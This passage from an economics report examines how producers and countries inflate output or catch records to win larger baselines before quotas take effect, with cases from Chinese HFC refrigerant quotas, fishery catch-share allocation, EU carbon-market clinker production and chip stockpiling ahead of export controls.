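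Quotas therefore probably matter less to SRF's decision to run its plants at full capacity than to a newcomer's decision to open a large R32 plant just before the limits begin. Producers' behaviour in 2027 will provide some evidence, because output that year will no longer count towards the national baseline and the freeze will not yet have started. If they cut production while prices stay high, quotas were probably an important motive.

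China would have needed more HFCs in any case, because it was replacing HCFCs in new air conditioners. That demand can explain why output grew over several years, but not why companies sold at two-thirds of cost and planned to stop doing so when the reference period ended.

### What larger baselines mean for emissions

Extra production in the baseline years has a lasting effect because later quotas are percentages of baseline production. Suppose a company made one extra tonne of R32 in each of the three baseline years, and the ministry applies the treaty's cuts equally to all companies. The company could then make an extra tonne a year through 2028, 0.9 tonnes a year from 2029, 0.7 from 2035 and 0.5 from 2040. By the end of 2044, its extra quota would total 16.4 tonnes, more than five times the three extra tonnes it made originally. The treaty counts a tonne of R32 as 675 tonnes of carbon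 dioxide, so if all 16.4 tonnes leaked, they would be equivalent to about 11,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

China's national cap on HFCs is loose. The country's consumption in 2023 was equivalent to 769 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, only 85% of its limit, according to *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants*, an article by the environmental campaign group EIA UK. Even after the 10% cut in 2029, China could use 45 million tonnes more than it did in 2023, and the next cut doesn't come until 2035.

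The race for quotas accounts for only part of the gap between the limit and recent use. The HCFC allowance would have created a gap even if every company had produced only what it could sell at a profit. EIA UK criticises the baseline formula as a whole and does not estimate how much of the gap came from companies seeking quotas.

Not every extra tonne of quota leads to an extra tonne of emissions. Some of the gas may replace refrigerants that cause more warming, and technicians can recover and destroy some of it when they scrap old equipment. Product rules may also reduce demand faster than the quotas do. From 2029, China will ban the manufacture of most room air conditioners for its home market if their refrigerant causes more than 750 times as much warming as carbon dioxide. R32, the gas that companies sold at the heaviest reported loss, falls just below that threshold, so the ban will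 do little to reduce its use.

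## Fishing for catch history before quotas

China's refrigerant makers had more than three years' notice of when their baseline years would begin. Fishery managers in the United States try to avoid giving such notice. When they start to consider quotas, they publish a control date and warn that fish caught after it may not count. For Pacific whiting, they kept the date through seven years of delay and two lawsuits. In the South Pacific, negotiators shifted the years that counted, and governments reportedly hurried to build up catch records during the talks.

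### Why past catch usually decides the shares

Fishery managers often set a total allowable catch, the weight of fish that all boats together may take in a season. If they set only this limit, each crew has to hurry before the others use it up. Under a catch share programme, a fisherman, company or community receives a secure share of the total and no longer needs to race the others for it (NOAA Fisheries, *U.S. Catch Share Programs Background*).

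In *How Have Catch Shares Been Allocated?* (2012), the economist John Lynham compiled the rules for dividing the quota in 158 large fisheries around the world that had adopted catch shares by 2004. Managers allocated all or nearly all of the quota by catch history, meaning the record of past catch, in 54% of these fisheries, and at least some of it that way in 91%. Only 3% relied on auctions and 6% on equal shares, while the rest combined several methods.

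Allocating quotas by catch history helps win the consent of fishermen already in the fishery and credits them for the money and work they have put in. Even when quotas are split equally, managers usually need catch records to decide who is eligible.

### Building a record

Someone who expects quotas can build catch history by fishing more days, moving a boat over from another fishery or buying a boat to enter the fishery. As in the sharing formula, any quota they gain comes out of other people's shares. The race also depletes the fish that the quotas are supposed to protect and leaves the fishery with more boats than it needs.

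Costello and Grainger point out in *Grandfathering with Anticipation* that the rule for allocating quota can do harm before trading starts, because firms change how much they extract once they expect the rule. They single out traditional grandfathering as the worst example. Economists had long treated the first allocation as a question of who gets the money, since tradable quota should end up with the most efficient boats whoever receives it first.

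How much an owner can gain depends on which years count and when managers reveal them. New Zealand introduced quotas in 1986 and let inshore fishermen pick their best two years from 1982 to 1984. Officials sent them their catch figures in 1985, when all three years were over, so the fishermen could no longer add to their records.

Iceland was less careful. It gave cod and haddock boats shares based on their catches in 1981–1983. But from 1985 to 1987, Lynham reports, an owner could swap the quota for a limit on fishing effort, catch a lot of fish under that limit, and so obtain a larger share. This form of updating rewarded heavy fishing after the quotas had begun. Icelandic managers now normally base shares in any new programme on the three most recent years, so an owner who expects one can guess which years will count.

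A long reference period makes a late burst of fishing less useful. Under New Zealand's rule, an extra tonne in one of the two chosen years would have added half a tonne to the average. Pacific whiting managers counted the best eight of ten years, so an extra tonne in one of those eight would have added only about an eighth of a tonne.

### The control date for Pacific whiting

In 2003 the Pacific Fishery Management Council, which plans the fisheries off the US west coast, began to consider individual quotas, possibly allocated by catch history, for boats that trawl for Pacific whiting and other groundfish. The National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), which reviews the council's plans, worried that this would encourage owners to fish harder in the meantime. On 9 January 2004 it published a control date of 6 November 2003, according to Judge Ikuta's opinion in *Pacific Dawn v. Pritzker* (2016).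 Because the date had already passed, owners who read the notice could no longer increase their catch before it.

The notice said only that the council "may decide not to count" later fishing. A control date therefore lowers p in the payoff condition (the chance that this year's catch will earn quota) but doesn't reduce it to zero. An owner who expects the council to give in and count later fishing still has some reason to fish for history.

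NMFS therefore considered its own credibility in choosing the policy. It argued that if councils kept announcing control dates and then abandoning them, each new date would become "a signal to harvesters to intensify their efforts". It also thought a later cutoff would be unfair to owners who had taken the warning seriously.

The quotas took effect in January 2011. Boats got credit for 1994–2003, in line with the control date. Shore-based processors, which received 20% of the shore-based whiting quota, got credit for 1998–2004, a year past that date. NMFS explained the extra year in its final rule, *Fisheries Off West Coast States; Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery; Trawl Rationalization Program* (2013). The first control date notice had not listed processors as possible quota recipients, and NMFS didn't clarify until 2005 that the date applied to them. Some processors had invested before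 the notice in plants that did not start earning history until 2003 or 2004. NMFS also considered processors less likely to race for history, because a processing plant can't move between fisheries as a boat can.

### Two lawsuits

A group of fishing companies sued over the allocation. In December 2011 a federal district court ruled that NMFS had not adequately explained why it used 2003 for some purposes and 2004 for others. The court left the quotas in force and gave the agency until April 2013 to reconsider.

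The council then compared the existing years with alternatives that ran as late as 2010. Switching to the most recent catch history would have shifted 17% of the quota among shore-based boats, 18% among boats that deliver to processing ships at sea, and 3% among processors. After three meetings and more than seven hours of public testimony, the council recommended no change, and NMFS agreed. Several owners supported keeping the old years even though the later ones would have given them more quota.

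Two of the companies, the harvester Pacific Dawn and the processor Jessie's Ilwaco Fish Co., sued again. Both had been much more active just before 2010 than in the years that counted. US law requires managers to consider "present participation", and the companies argued that a record ending in 2003 or 2004 could not represent the present. Ikuta and the other appeal judges also doubted that it could. But in August 2016, when the control date was almost 13 years old, they ruled that NMFS had considered recent fishing and had good reasons to give it less weight, including the need to keep control dates credible.

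### Did the date hold back fishing?

The whiting case shows that a control date can hold up legally, but it is weaker evidence that a control date restrains the fleet. The number of vessels generally rose after 2004, and the shore-based season grew shorter even though the allowable catch had increased, a sign that the fleet had more capacity than it needed. According to the Pacific Fishery Management Council and NMFS's *Reconsideration of Initial Catch Share Allocations* (2013), six permits and eight processors entered the shore-based fishery for the first time after 2003.

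Some of these owners may have hoped that the council would move the date. They also had an ordinary commercial reason to expand, because foreign demand for headed and gutted whiting was growing. NMFS conceded that it couldn't separate speculative fishing from the rest, or tell whether speculation would have been worse without the control date. Some owners told the agency that the date had led them to retire boats instead of upgrading them. Their testimony is useful, but they had quota at stake.

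Neither the whiting documents nor Lynham's survey measures how much of the catch came from fishing done purely to build history. To measure that, a researcher would need a comparable fleet that expected no quotas, or some other way to estimate what the same boats would have caught anyway. Lynham warns that establishing the effects of an allocation method from such data would be extremely difficult.

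The control date did change what owners could gain by trading permits. Catch history transferred with the permit, so a buyer could obtain a larger baseline without catching more fish. After 2003, permit prices reportedly varied a good deal with the history attached, and 18 permits changed hands by the end of 2010. Seeking quota this way is fairly harmless to the fish stock, because it moves existing history between owners without changing the total.

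### When the date grows old

A control date works best if quotas follow soon, because the longer the delay, the less the catch record resembles the fishery that the quotas will govern. The table uses Lynham's dates for the foreign fisheries, Ikuta's for halibut and sablefish, and those in the NMFS rule for whiting.

| Fishery | Years that counted | Quotas adopted | Years since the last counted year |
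|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland, cod and other bottom fish | 1981–1983 | 1984 | 1 |
| New Zealand, inshore | Best two of 1982–1984 | 1986 | 2 |
| US Pacific halibut and sablefish | 1984–1990 | 1993 | 3 |
| US Pacific whiting, processors | 1998–2004 | 2010 | 6 |
| US Pacific whiting, boats | 1994–2003 | 2010 | 7 |
| British Columbia, groundfish trawl | 1986–1989 | 1997 | 8 |

In 1996 a US appeal court upheld the rule for halibut and sablefish but wrote that its three-year gap "pushed the limits of reasonableness". The gap for whiting boats was more than twice as long. In British Columbia, owners who had entered the fishery in the late 1980s and early 1990s resented that the catch record ended in 1989.

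The whiting quotas show how an old cutoff date for catch history can hurt newer entrants. Critics counted 21 permits that had no shore-based whiting landings from 2004 to 2010 but received 10.2% of the shore-based quota. Courthouse News reported that Pacific Dawn called this a "windfall" for companies that had left the fishery. A processor that started in 2006 and became a significant buyer received no quota.

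NMFS replied that many owners of idle permits were still fishing for whiting with other permits or in another part of the fishery. Permits whose owners had left whiting altogether received only 1.65% of the shore-based quota. That 1.65% better measures how much quota went to people who had quit. The larger figure, for all idle permits, matters more to an active boat owner who has to lease quota, whether or not the holder still fishes elsewhere.

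Leasing kept the fish from going uncaught. In 2011, 39 shore-based permits with a fifth of the quota were not fished, while 23 others were used to land more than their own allocations. One critic estimated that leasing the quota held by the 21 idle permits would cost $680,000 a year, which implies a lease price of 30% of the value of the catch. NMFS thought that rate might be high but representative. The old date therefore probably did little harm to the fishery's efficiency, but it made newer businesses pay older ones for access.

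NMFS accepted that drawback because the alternative would have rewarded owners for expanding an overcrowded fleet. It also argued that the date had not become outdated, since the council had worked on the programme continuously. Continuous work seems a reasonable test, because if talks stop for years and then resume, owners can hardly be expected to have planned around a date from the first round.

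### Jack mackerel in the South Pacific

In international waters, no single government can impose a control date on everyone. Australia, New Zealand and Chile began talks in 2006 on creating a body to manage fish other than tuna in the high seas of the South Pacific, according to FiskerForum's *Commission welcomes recovery measures for South Pacific jack mackerel fishery*. The talks produced the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO). One of the main stocks was jack mackerel, which lives in open water off South America.

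In 2007 the participants agreed on interim measures to hold fishing steady until a treaty was ready. At first, each country was to limit its fleet's gross tonnage, a measure of the ships' size, rather than its catch. The limit was the tonnage recorded in the area in 2007. Under the text published by SPRFMO, governments were asked to report that tonnage by 1 January 2008 and to confirm from satellite records, catch reports or port calls that the ships had been there.

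This was a reasonable attempt at a cutoff, but it had several weaknesses. The measures were voluntary. The count covered all of 2007, so a government that learned of the rule during the year could still send more ships before the year ended. A country with an older catch history that had not fished in 2007 could enter in 2008 or 2009, subject only to "voluntary restraint". The limit also applied to tonnage, so it did not stop ships from fishing more days.

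The records were also uneven. SPRFMO's *Report on Interim Management Measures* has separate lists for ships that governments had authorised to fish and ships confirmed as fishing, and some governments reported tonnage in an older unit. The separate lists matter for baselines because authorising a ship costs a government almost nothing, so only the list of confirmed ships is evidence of actual fishing.

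By 2009 the cutoff was moving later. A draft by the chair of the talks, published by SPRFMO, would have let each country keep the tonnage that had been active in 2007, 2008 or 2009. Countries would have kept what they added after the first cutoff, and those that had held back would have gained nothing from their restraint. US fishery managers refused to move the cutoff later for whiting because they feared it would undermine the next control date.

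In a statement in Scoop's *Rules to manage the ghosts of South Pacific fish?*, critics at the time complained of "a rush by countries to try to stack up a fishing and catch history" to support later claims. They added that scientists had told the delegates that fishing was well above what the jack mackerel could withstand, and that many extra boats still planned to fish. This is an advocate's account and does not show how strong the motive was, but it fits the incentives that the interim measures had created.

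The delegates adopted the treaty on 14 November 2009. SPRFMO recorded that Vanuatu still reserved its position on how much tonnage it would have in the fishery in 2010 and indicated that the interim measures would not bind it.

By early 2012 the participants had agreed to limit catches directly, holding that year's jack mackerel catch to 40% of a 2010 baseline, which gave the European Union 27,000 tonnes, as FiskerForum reported. If the EU's limit followed the same percentage, its baseline was about 67,500 tonnes. The European Commission welcomed the cut as in line with scientific advice but complained that some participants were not cooperating.

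The baseline year had now moved from 2007 to 2010, after the treaty talks had ended. If each country's limit was 40% of its own baseline, each tonne it caught in 2010 added 0.4 tonnes to its 2012 limit. A country that had kept its boats at home in 2010 to protect the stock would have received a lower limit.

The race for catch history was probably not the only reason the stock needed such a cut. The fish were valuable and nobody effectively controlled them, so fleets would have caught them even if the delegates had promised to ignore catch history. Without the talks, though, countries would have had less reason to send ships on barely profitable voyages.

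### Whose catch is it?

Countries can also dispute catch records that nobody inflated. For about 15 years, members of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) have been negotiating a system for sharing tuna catches. Part of the problem is that fleets from distant countries catch much of their tuna inside other members' coastal zones. According to IPNLF, a charity that supports pole-and-line tuna fishing, members dispute whether those catches should count toward the history of the coastal state or of the country whose flag the ship flies.

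Suppose foreign ships catch 10,000 tonnes a year in an island state's waters and its own boats catch 2,000. The island's baseline is 2,000 tonnes if only its own boats' catch counts, and 12,000 if all the catch in its waters counts. The choice of rule alone makes the baseline six times as large, with no extra fishing, so a control date cannot settle which rule to use.

Perraudeau, who writes for the same charity, reports that coastal states were also divided among themselves over how much weight to give catch history, the amount of fish in their waters and the size of their coastal zones. Some members wanted to exempt small-scale fishing, but others objected that this would defeat the purpose of the system. Small-scale catches are also poorly recorded in some countries, so officials have considered estimating them from the size of a country's zone or its fish stocks.

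Meanwhile, members have continued to fish under partial agreements. The commission adopted measures to rebuild yellowfin tuna in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2021, but catches from 2016 to 2022 were higher than in 2015. IPNLF's *Statement on the conclusion of the 30th session* attributes this to weak cuts and to members' right to object to a measure, which several have used. If catch history decides the eventual shares, a member that objects and keeps fishing could have a better record than one that complies.

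In 2026 IOTC members agreed on a yellowfin limit of 436,867 tonnes a year for 2027 and 2028, about 11% below current catches (Baird Maritime, *EU secures sustainable tuna management and fairer rules at IOTC 2026*, 2026). The agreement brought major objectors back into the system, which may have justified some generosity towards them. The wider allocation talks were still unfinished, and the committee on allocation criteria scheduled its next meeting for 13–14 October (IOTC, *17th Meeting of the Technical Committee on Allocation Criteria (TCAC)*).

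### A rush before a ban

The clearest measurement of fishing ahead of a restriction comes from a marine reserve, where there were no quotas to win. On 1 January 2015, Kiribati closed the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, a stretch of the central Pacific about the size of California, to fishing. The University of Oregon's *Plans for marine reserves can spark overfishing, study finds* describes how Grant McDermott and three colleagues used satellite tracks of ships to study what happened before the closure.

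They found that ships more than doubled their fishing effort in the area after it was earmarked for protection. The reserve therefore started with fewer fish, a setback equivalent to losing a year and a half of the ban's benefit. In the abstract, reproduced by the food-research platform TABLE, they estimate that similar rushes elsewhere could temporarily raise the share of overexploited fisheries from 65% to 72%. The 72% figure assumes that other announcements would have the same effect, which evidence from one reserve cannot establish.

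These crews were taking fish that would soon be out of reach, not building catch history. The closure gave no one a share of future fishing in the reserve, so a larger record there would have earned them nothing. In emLab's *The blue paradox*, one of the researchers compares this to the "green paradox", in which expecting a climate policy leads firms to extract or use more of a resource before the policy begins.

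A control date would not have prevented the rush before the closure, because it only removes the reward for building a catch record. A shorter interval between announcement and closure would have left less time for the rush. A crew that expects a tight quota instead of a closure may want both to build a record and to fish before the limit takes effect, and its satellite track would look the same with either motive.

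### The case for rewarding past catch

Lynham writes that most economists would prefer to auction fishing rights because the public then receives the value of the resource and newcomers can compete on equal terms. Anderson, Arnason and Libecap (2011), in *Efficiency Advantages of Grandfathering in Rights-Based Fisheries Management*, argue that this overlooks how fishermen create that value by finding stocks, developing ways to catch and sell them, and sometimes working together to let them recover. Fishermen who expect to receive the resulting rights can expect a better return on this work and borrow more cheaply to pay for it, so they have more reason to begin than if they expected to buy the rights at auction.

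Experience with auctions gives this some support. Russia auctioned quotas in its Far East from 2001 to 2003 and raised substantial revenue, but the industry's profits fell, its debts rose, and illegal fishing may have increased. The government ended the auctions in 2004. Estonia also abandoned its auctions, under pressure from its fishing industry.

Lynham also reports that governments later revised 52% of the allocations that used auctions and 41% of those that used catch history. This comparison depends heavily on Estonia and Russia, which account for 19 of the 25 revised auctions. Their fisheries also appear in both groups because they used catch history as well. Without those two countries, governments revised 21% of the auction allocations and 33% of the others.

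The larger difficulty is that when every tonne counts up to the last moment before quotas, the same expectation encourages two very different kinds of investment. A fisherman who discovers a stock makes the fishery more valuable, while one who brings another boat into a crowded fishery to build catch history mostly takes quota from the others and adds to the fleet's costs.

An early control date can partly separate them, because it rewards the people who developed a fishery before quotas were expected and gives nothing to those who arrive for the quotas. But it also gives nothing to a later entrant with a good idea, such as the processor that began buying whiting in 2006. Managers could auction part of the quota or set it aside for such firms, while still giving most of it to those with an older record. Chile did something similar in several fisheries in the 1990s. It auctioned 90% or 100%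 of the quota at first, then reduced every holding by 10% a year so that newcomers could always bid for some.

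## Free allowances and output in the EU carbon market

Like the Pacific whiting fishery, the European Union's carbon market has relied on past records that firms can no longer change, but it has also let current output count towards free allowances. The EU publishes emissions for individual plants, so economists can estimate how firms responded. The best-measured response came in 2012, when cement makers apparently produced 6.4 million tonnes of surplus clinker, which they grind to make cement, to keep their free allowances.

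### Three sets of rules

The EU Emissions Trading System began in 2005. Power stations and factories must surrender one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, so the number of allowances issued caps their total emissions. Firms get some allowances free and buy the rest. A plant's free allowances therefore don't limit its emissions, but each one is worth its market price because the firm can sell any it doesn't need.

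| Years | Basis of free allowances | Effect of current output |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2012 | National plans, based largely on past emissions | None within a period, but the next plan could use newer records |
| 2013–2020 | A product benchmark multiplied by historical output | A cut if output falls below half of the historical level |
| Since 2021 | The same calculation | An adjustment if average output over two years changes by 15% |

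In the first two trading periods, each government wrote a plan that set the country's total allowances and divided them among plants (Schleich, Betz and Rogge, *EU Emission Trading*, 2007). EU-wide rules replaced these plans in 2013. Most power stations then had to buy their allowances, but manufacturers still received many for free, because the EU feared that they would otherwise move production abroad.

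According to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*, a benchmark reflects the average emissions per unit of product at the most efficient tenth of plants. Two plants that made the same amount of a product in the past get the same free allowances, even if one emitted far more. From 2013, past output meant a plant's median annual output in 2005–2008 or 2009–2010, whichever was higher. The Commission adopted this rule in April 2011, after both periods had ended.

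If the plants' combined claims exceeded the amount available, the EU multiplied each claim by the same correction factor. López Hernández (2026), in *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system*, reports that the factor fell from 94.27% in 2013 to 78.01% in 2020. In those years one plant's larger claim reduced the others' allowances, as in the formula for a fixed cap. From 2021 to 2025 the factor was 100%, so a larger claim did not reduce the other plants' allowances.

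### Why the date of the record matters

Suppose an allowance to emit one tonne costs €20 and a firm can avoid emitting that tonne for €10. If its free allowances depend only on years that are already over, the firm should cut the tonne, even if it holds all the allowances it needs, because it can sell the spare allowance for €20. The free allowances make the firm richer but give it no reason to emit more.

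Now suppose the firm expects each tonne it emits this year to earn it some free allowances in the next period. The net cost of emitting a tonne becomes

P₁ − u × P₂

where P₁ is today's allowance price, P₂ is the present value of a future allowance and u is the number of future allowances earned per tonne. If both prices are €20 and u is 0.8, emitting a tonne costs only €4, and the €10 cut no longer pays. If the firm sees only a 50% chance of such an update, the expected net cost is €12 and the cut is just worthwhile.

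Böhringer and Lange (2005), in *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances*, analysed this incentive in a two-period model. They found that the best allocation rule depends on whether the firms' own behaviour can change the allowance price. It cannot in a small market that trades with a much larger one, and the best rule for the second period must then ignore everything an individual firm did in the first (Lange and Böhringer, 2003 working paper). The second-best rules generally use both past emissions and past output.

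In a closed market with its own cap, updating by emissions can be harmless. Every firm wants to emit more to earn future allowances, but the cap stops them from all doing so, and the current allowance price rises instead. In the example it would rise to €36, which brings the net cost of emitting back to €20. Updating by output has no such offset, because it subsidises production as well as emissions. The best rule in the closed model therefore gives allowances in proportion to first-period emissions, plus an amount that no firm can influence.

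This reassuring result holds only if a cap already binds while firms build their records. Before a first cap begins, there is no allowance price to rise, so firms can expand freely, as China's refrigerant makers did.

### Emissions inflation in the pilot phase

The market's pilot phase, from 2005 to 2007, had a loose cap. Firms also knew that governments would soon write new plans for 2008–2012, and some proposals would have used 2005 emissions as the baseline.

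Anderson and Di Maria (2011), in *Abatement and allocation in the pilot phase of the EU ETS*, estimated what each country's plants would have emitted without the market. Slides on an earlier version, by Anderson, Di Maria and Convery, describe the method. They fitted a statistical model to industrial emissions in 25 countries from 1990 to 2007, using the previous year's emissions, economic activity, electricity prices and the weather, then scaled the results to the plants in the market. They counted emissions below the estimate as abatement and emissions above it as "emissions inflation". Austria's plants, for example, emitted 33.37 million tonnes in 2005 against an estimate of 32.96 million, which is inflation of 0.41 million tonnes.

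The totals changed a great deal between the working paper by Di Maria, Anderson and Convery (2009) and the published article.

| Estimate for 2005–2007 | 2009 version | 2011 version |
|---|---|---|
| Over-allocation (million allowances) | 376 | 280 |
| Abatement (million tonnes) | 107 | 247 |
| Emissions inflation (million tonnes) | 119 | 73 |
| Net change in emissions (million tonnes) | +12 | −174 |

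In the published version, inflation comes to about 1.2% of all emissions in the market. The net fall in emissions is 174 million tonnes, or nearly 3%, which agrees with several other studies in a UK government evidence review. The earlier version showed almost no net effect. *Over-allocation or abatement* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2008) gives a more optimistic estimate than either version, cited in the slides as 130 to 200 million tonnes of abatement in 2005 alone.

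The inflation estimate also counts the error as inflation whenever the model predicts emissions that are too low for a country, so the total would be above zero even if no firm had emitted more on purpose. Conversely, it misses inflation at one plant if another plant in the same country made an equal cut. Anderson and Di Maria suggest only that uncertainty about future policy was a possible cause. Their result is compatible with firms emitting more to earn future allowances, but it is weak evidence that they did.

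### A plant just below the threshold

Under the rules that began in 2013, a plant kept all its free allowances if its output in the previous year was at least 50% of its historical level. Between 25% and 50% it got half of them, between 10% and 25% it got a quarter, and below 10% it got none. The EU wanted to stop giving large numbers of surplus allowances to nearly idle plants. But cement demand had fallen by half or more in several countries since 2007, so many plants were close to a threshold in 2012, the first year that counted.

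Branger, Ponssard and colleagues (2015), in *EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds*, work through the case of a plant with a historical output of 1 million tonnes of clinker and enough demand for only 400,000. Its full free allocation for 2013 is

0.9427 × 0.766 × 1,000,000 = about 722,000 allowances

The first number is the correction factor and the second is the benchmark, in tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of clinker. At 40% of its historical output, the plant would get only half of its free allowances, about 361,000. By making another 100,000 tonnes, it reaches the threshold and keeps the other half. Making the extra clinker emits 80,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and uses up as many allowances, so the plant gains 281,000. At €8 each, those allowances are worth about €2.25 million, or €22 for every extra tonne of clinker.

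The plant can therefore lose up to €22 a tonne on making and selling the surplus and still gain overall. For comparison, Branger and colleagues cite an estimate of about €20 a tonne for shipping clinker from Alexandria to Rotterdam. The same calculation for other starting points shows that the reward per tonne falls quickly with distance from the threshold.

| Output before gaming, as share of historical level | Extra clinker needed (tonnes) | Net gain (€ million) | Gain per extra tonne (€) |
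|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 10,000 | 2.82 | 282 |
| 45% | 50,000 | 2.57 | 51 |
| 40% | 100,000 | 2.25 | 22 |
| 30% | 200,000 | 1.61 | 8 |

Unlike a Chinese refrigerant quota, the reward lasts for only one year, so a plant has to repeat the exercise to keep its allowances.

### Excess clinker in 2012

Branger and colleagues studied 246 clinker plants. The EU doesn't publish each plant's output, so they used its published emissions as a substitute, since these closely follow clinker output. They used data for 2008–2011 to estimate how plants' output responded to national cement consumption and other factors. They then predicted what each plant would have produced in 2012 without the thresholds, and ran 10,000 simulations to measure the uncertainty.

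The table gives clinker output in millions of tonnes. Low-demand countries are those where cement consumption in 2011–2012 averaged less than 70% of its 2007 level.

| | Predicted | Actual | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 12.4 | 16.0 | 3.5 (28%) |
| Greece | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.0 (56%) |
| All low-demand countries | 47.2 | 54.4 | 7.2 (15%) |
| Other countries | 80.2 | 79.4 | −0.8 (−1%) |
| All countries | 127.4 | 133.8 | 6.4 (5%) |

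Spain and Greece account for about three-quarters of the excess in the low-demand countries. In the other countries, the difference is too small to distinguish from zero. The extra clinker added an estimated 5.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, over 5% of the sector's emissions. Since the EU caps emissions across all sectors, some of this increase may eventually be offset by lower emissions elsewhere.

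The 95% interval for the total excess runs from 2.3 to 10.2 million tonnes, which excludes zero but leaves its size quite uncertain. An earlier draft (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2014) put the excess at 5.8 million tonnes. The statistical model explains only about a fifth of the variation in plants' output changes. It also assumes that the thresholds had no effect on cement prices or consumption. Branger and colleagues base this assumption on industry interviews, but acknowledge that it departs from standard economic theory.

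The distribution of output among plants is stronger evidence. In the low-demand countries, plants clustered just above the 25% and 50% thresholds, which the prediction without thresholds did not show. The thresholds should have reduced free allowances at 50 of the 117 plants there, but they did so at only 20. An unexpected recovery in demand could have raised total output, but it would not have made plants cluster just above the thresholds. Cement executives also confirmed the practice in interviews for an earlier study.

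### Where the surplus went

Some companies met the thresholds by moving production between plants. In 2012, one company in Portugal raised output at one plant from 34% to 64% of its historical level, while output at its other two plants fell from 55% to 51% and from 71% to 60%. All three then qualified for their full allowances. Moving production this way adds transport costs but doesn't necessarily increase total clinker output.

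Companies also exported more, as the Norwegian cement cartel had done with its surplus. Net clinker exports from the low-demand countries rose from 1.9 million tonnes in 2011 to 6.2 million in 2012, mainly to Latin America and Africa. Much of that increase would probably have happened anyway because demand at home was falling. Branger and colleagues attribute 1.6 million tonnes of clinker exports to the thresholds, along with another 1.7 million tonnes contained in exported cement.

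By subtraction, the remaining 3.9 million tonnes went into cement with a higher share of clinker, though some may have been stored. The allowance rule therefore led companies to make more polluting cement, since replacing part of the clinker with cheaper materials, such as slag from steelworks, reduces emissions. In Spain, the clinker share rose from 76% to 82% in a single year.

Gaming was worth up to about €70 million across the sector at the carbon price of the time. That figure excludes the cost of disposing of the clinker, so the companies' profit was smaller.

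### Allowances in proportion to output

The thresholds saved far fewer allowances than they would have if companies had not responded to them. The savings below compare each outcome with a rule that has no thresholds.

| Rule for cement | Free allowances (million) | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 144.5 | – |
| Thresholds, without gaming | 123.2 | 15% |
| Thresholds, as companies responded | 138.1 | 4% |
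| In proportion to output | 98.2 | 32% |

Branger and colleagues conclude in the published article that a proportional rule would have worked much better than the thresholds. Under that rule, the extra 100,000 tonnes would have earned the plant in the example about 72,000 allowances and used 80,000. The plant would have lost about 8,000 allowances instead of gaining 281,000, so it would have had no reason to make clinker that it couldn't sell at a profit.

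But a rule that grants free allowances in proportion to output keeps updating each plant's allocation, so it subsidises every tonne produced. At €8 an allowance, the plant pays €6.40 for the carbon in a tonne of clinker and gets back about €5.80 in new allowances. Its net carbon cost is about 60 cents a tonne, so it has little reason to raise its price, and builders have little reason to use less cement. A very clean plant could receive more allowances for each extra tonne than it used to make it.

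The plant would still save €8 for each tonne of carbon dioxide that it cut from its kilns without reducing output. Updating allowances by emissions also subsidises output, but it weakens the incentive to produce more cleanly. For this reason, *Economic Implications of Alternative Allocation Schemes for Emission Allowances* (Böhringer and Lange, 2003) finds that, for a given allowance price, protecting production and jobs in heavy industry costs much less when free allowances are based on output rather than emissions.

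Companies' incentives also depend on which product the allowances follow. A company loses much of its reason to replace clinker with slag if allowances follow clinker, but if they follow cement, it can buy clinker from elsewhere and still collect them. California therefore used a hybrid measure that counts both clinker and mineral additives. Without a correction factor, a proportional rule also removes the limit on free allowances, because the total grows with output.

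### The rules since 2021

The present rules follow output more closely than the old thresholds did, but a plant's free allocation still changes only after a 15% change in its two-year average output. The Irish EPA's *Stationary installations* adds that the adjustment must amount to at least 100 allowances, and that firms must submit independently verified activity reports every year.

If the adjustment matches the full change in output, a plant at 84% of its historical level loses 16% of its allowances, while one at 86% loses none. Under the old rules, the loss was half. Averaging also makes it more expensive to get back over the threshold, since a plant must produce 20,000 extra tonnes in one year to raise its two-year average by 10,000. But plants now also gain allowances for a large enough rise in output, so one just short of a 15% increase has a reason to produce a little more. The Commission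 has adopted rules against manipulating these adjustments.

Firms can also seek a higher benchmark without producing anything. In June 2026 the EU cut the benchmarks for heat and fuel by 34%. These benchmarks apply where no product benchmark exists. After objections from governments and industry, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) offered around 80 million additional allowances under the two benchmarks for 2026–2030.

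Producers of cement, steel and several other goods are due to receive fewer free allowances for their output as the EU phases in a carbon charge on imports. Under current law, they get 97.5% of their normal free allocation in 2026, 14% in 2033 and none from 2034. Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission proposed delaying the end of the phase-out until 2038. Clean Air Task Force's *EU Emissions Trading System* (2026) notes that the wider reform was still a proposal in late November. If it becomes law, making more clinker could earn cement companies free allowances for up to four more years.

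## How chip firms have acted ahead of export controls and tariffs

Governments have restricted trade in chips and chipmaking machines, sometimes months after announcing that they would, and Chinese buyers used such delays to stockpile. Chip companies have had no production quotas to compete for. The closest equivalent so far to a quota with a baseline is a US tariff plan for Taiwanese firms, which ties their tariff-free imports to the American capacity they plan to build.

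### Chipmaking tools before the Dutch controls

Chip plants print circuits onto wafers with lithography machines, and the Dutch company ASML makes nearly all of the advanced ones. In March 2023 the Dutch government announced it would require export licences for some of ASML's deep-ultraviolet machines. China already had no access to the next, more advanced generation. The rule took effect on 1 September, but ASML held licences that let it continue shipping until the end of the year. Chinese chipmakers could therefore receive the machines for more than nine months after the announcement.

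| Quarter | China's share of ASML's system sales | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2023 | 8% | Dutch government announces its plan |
| April–June 2023 | 24% | Dutch government publishes the rule |
| July–September 2023 | 46% | Licence requirement begins |
| October–December 2023 | 39% | US widens its own rules; last shipments under the old licences |
| January–March 2024 | 49% | Dutch and US controls both in force |

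The first three shares come from ASML's quarterly results and the last two from TMTPost's *ASML Expects Strong Sales in China for 2024 Despite Tech Curbs*. Chinese customs data show that in December 2023, at the end of the window, China imported about $1.1 billion of lithography equipment from the Netherlands, roughly ten times as much as a year earlier.

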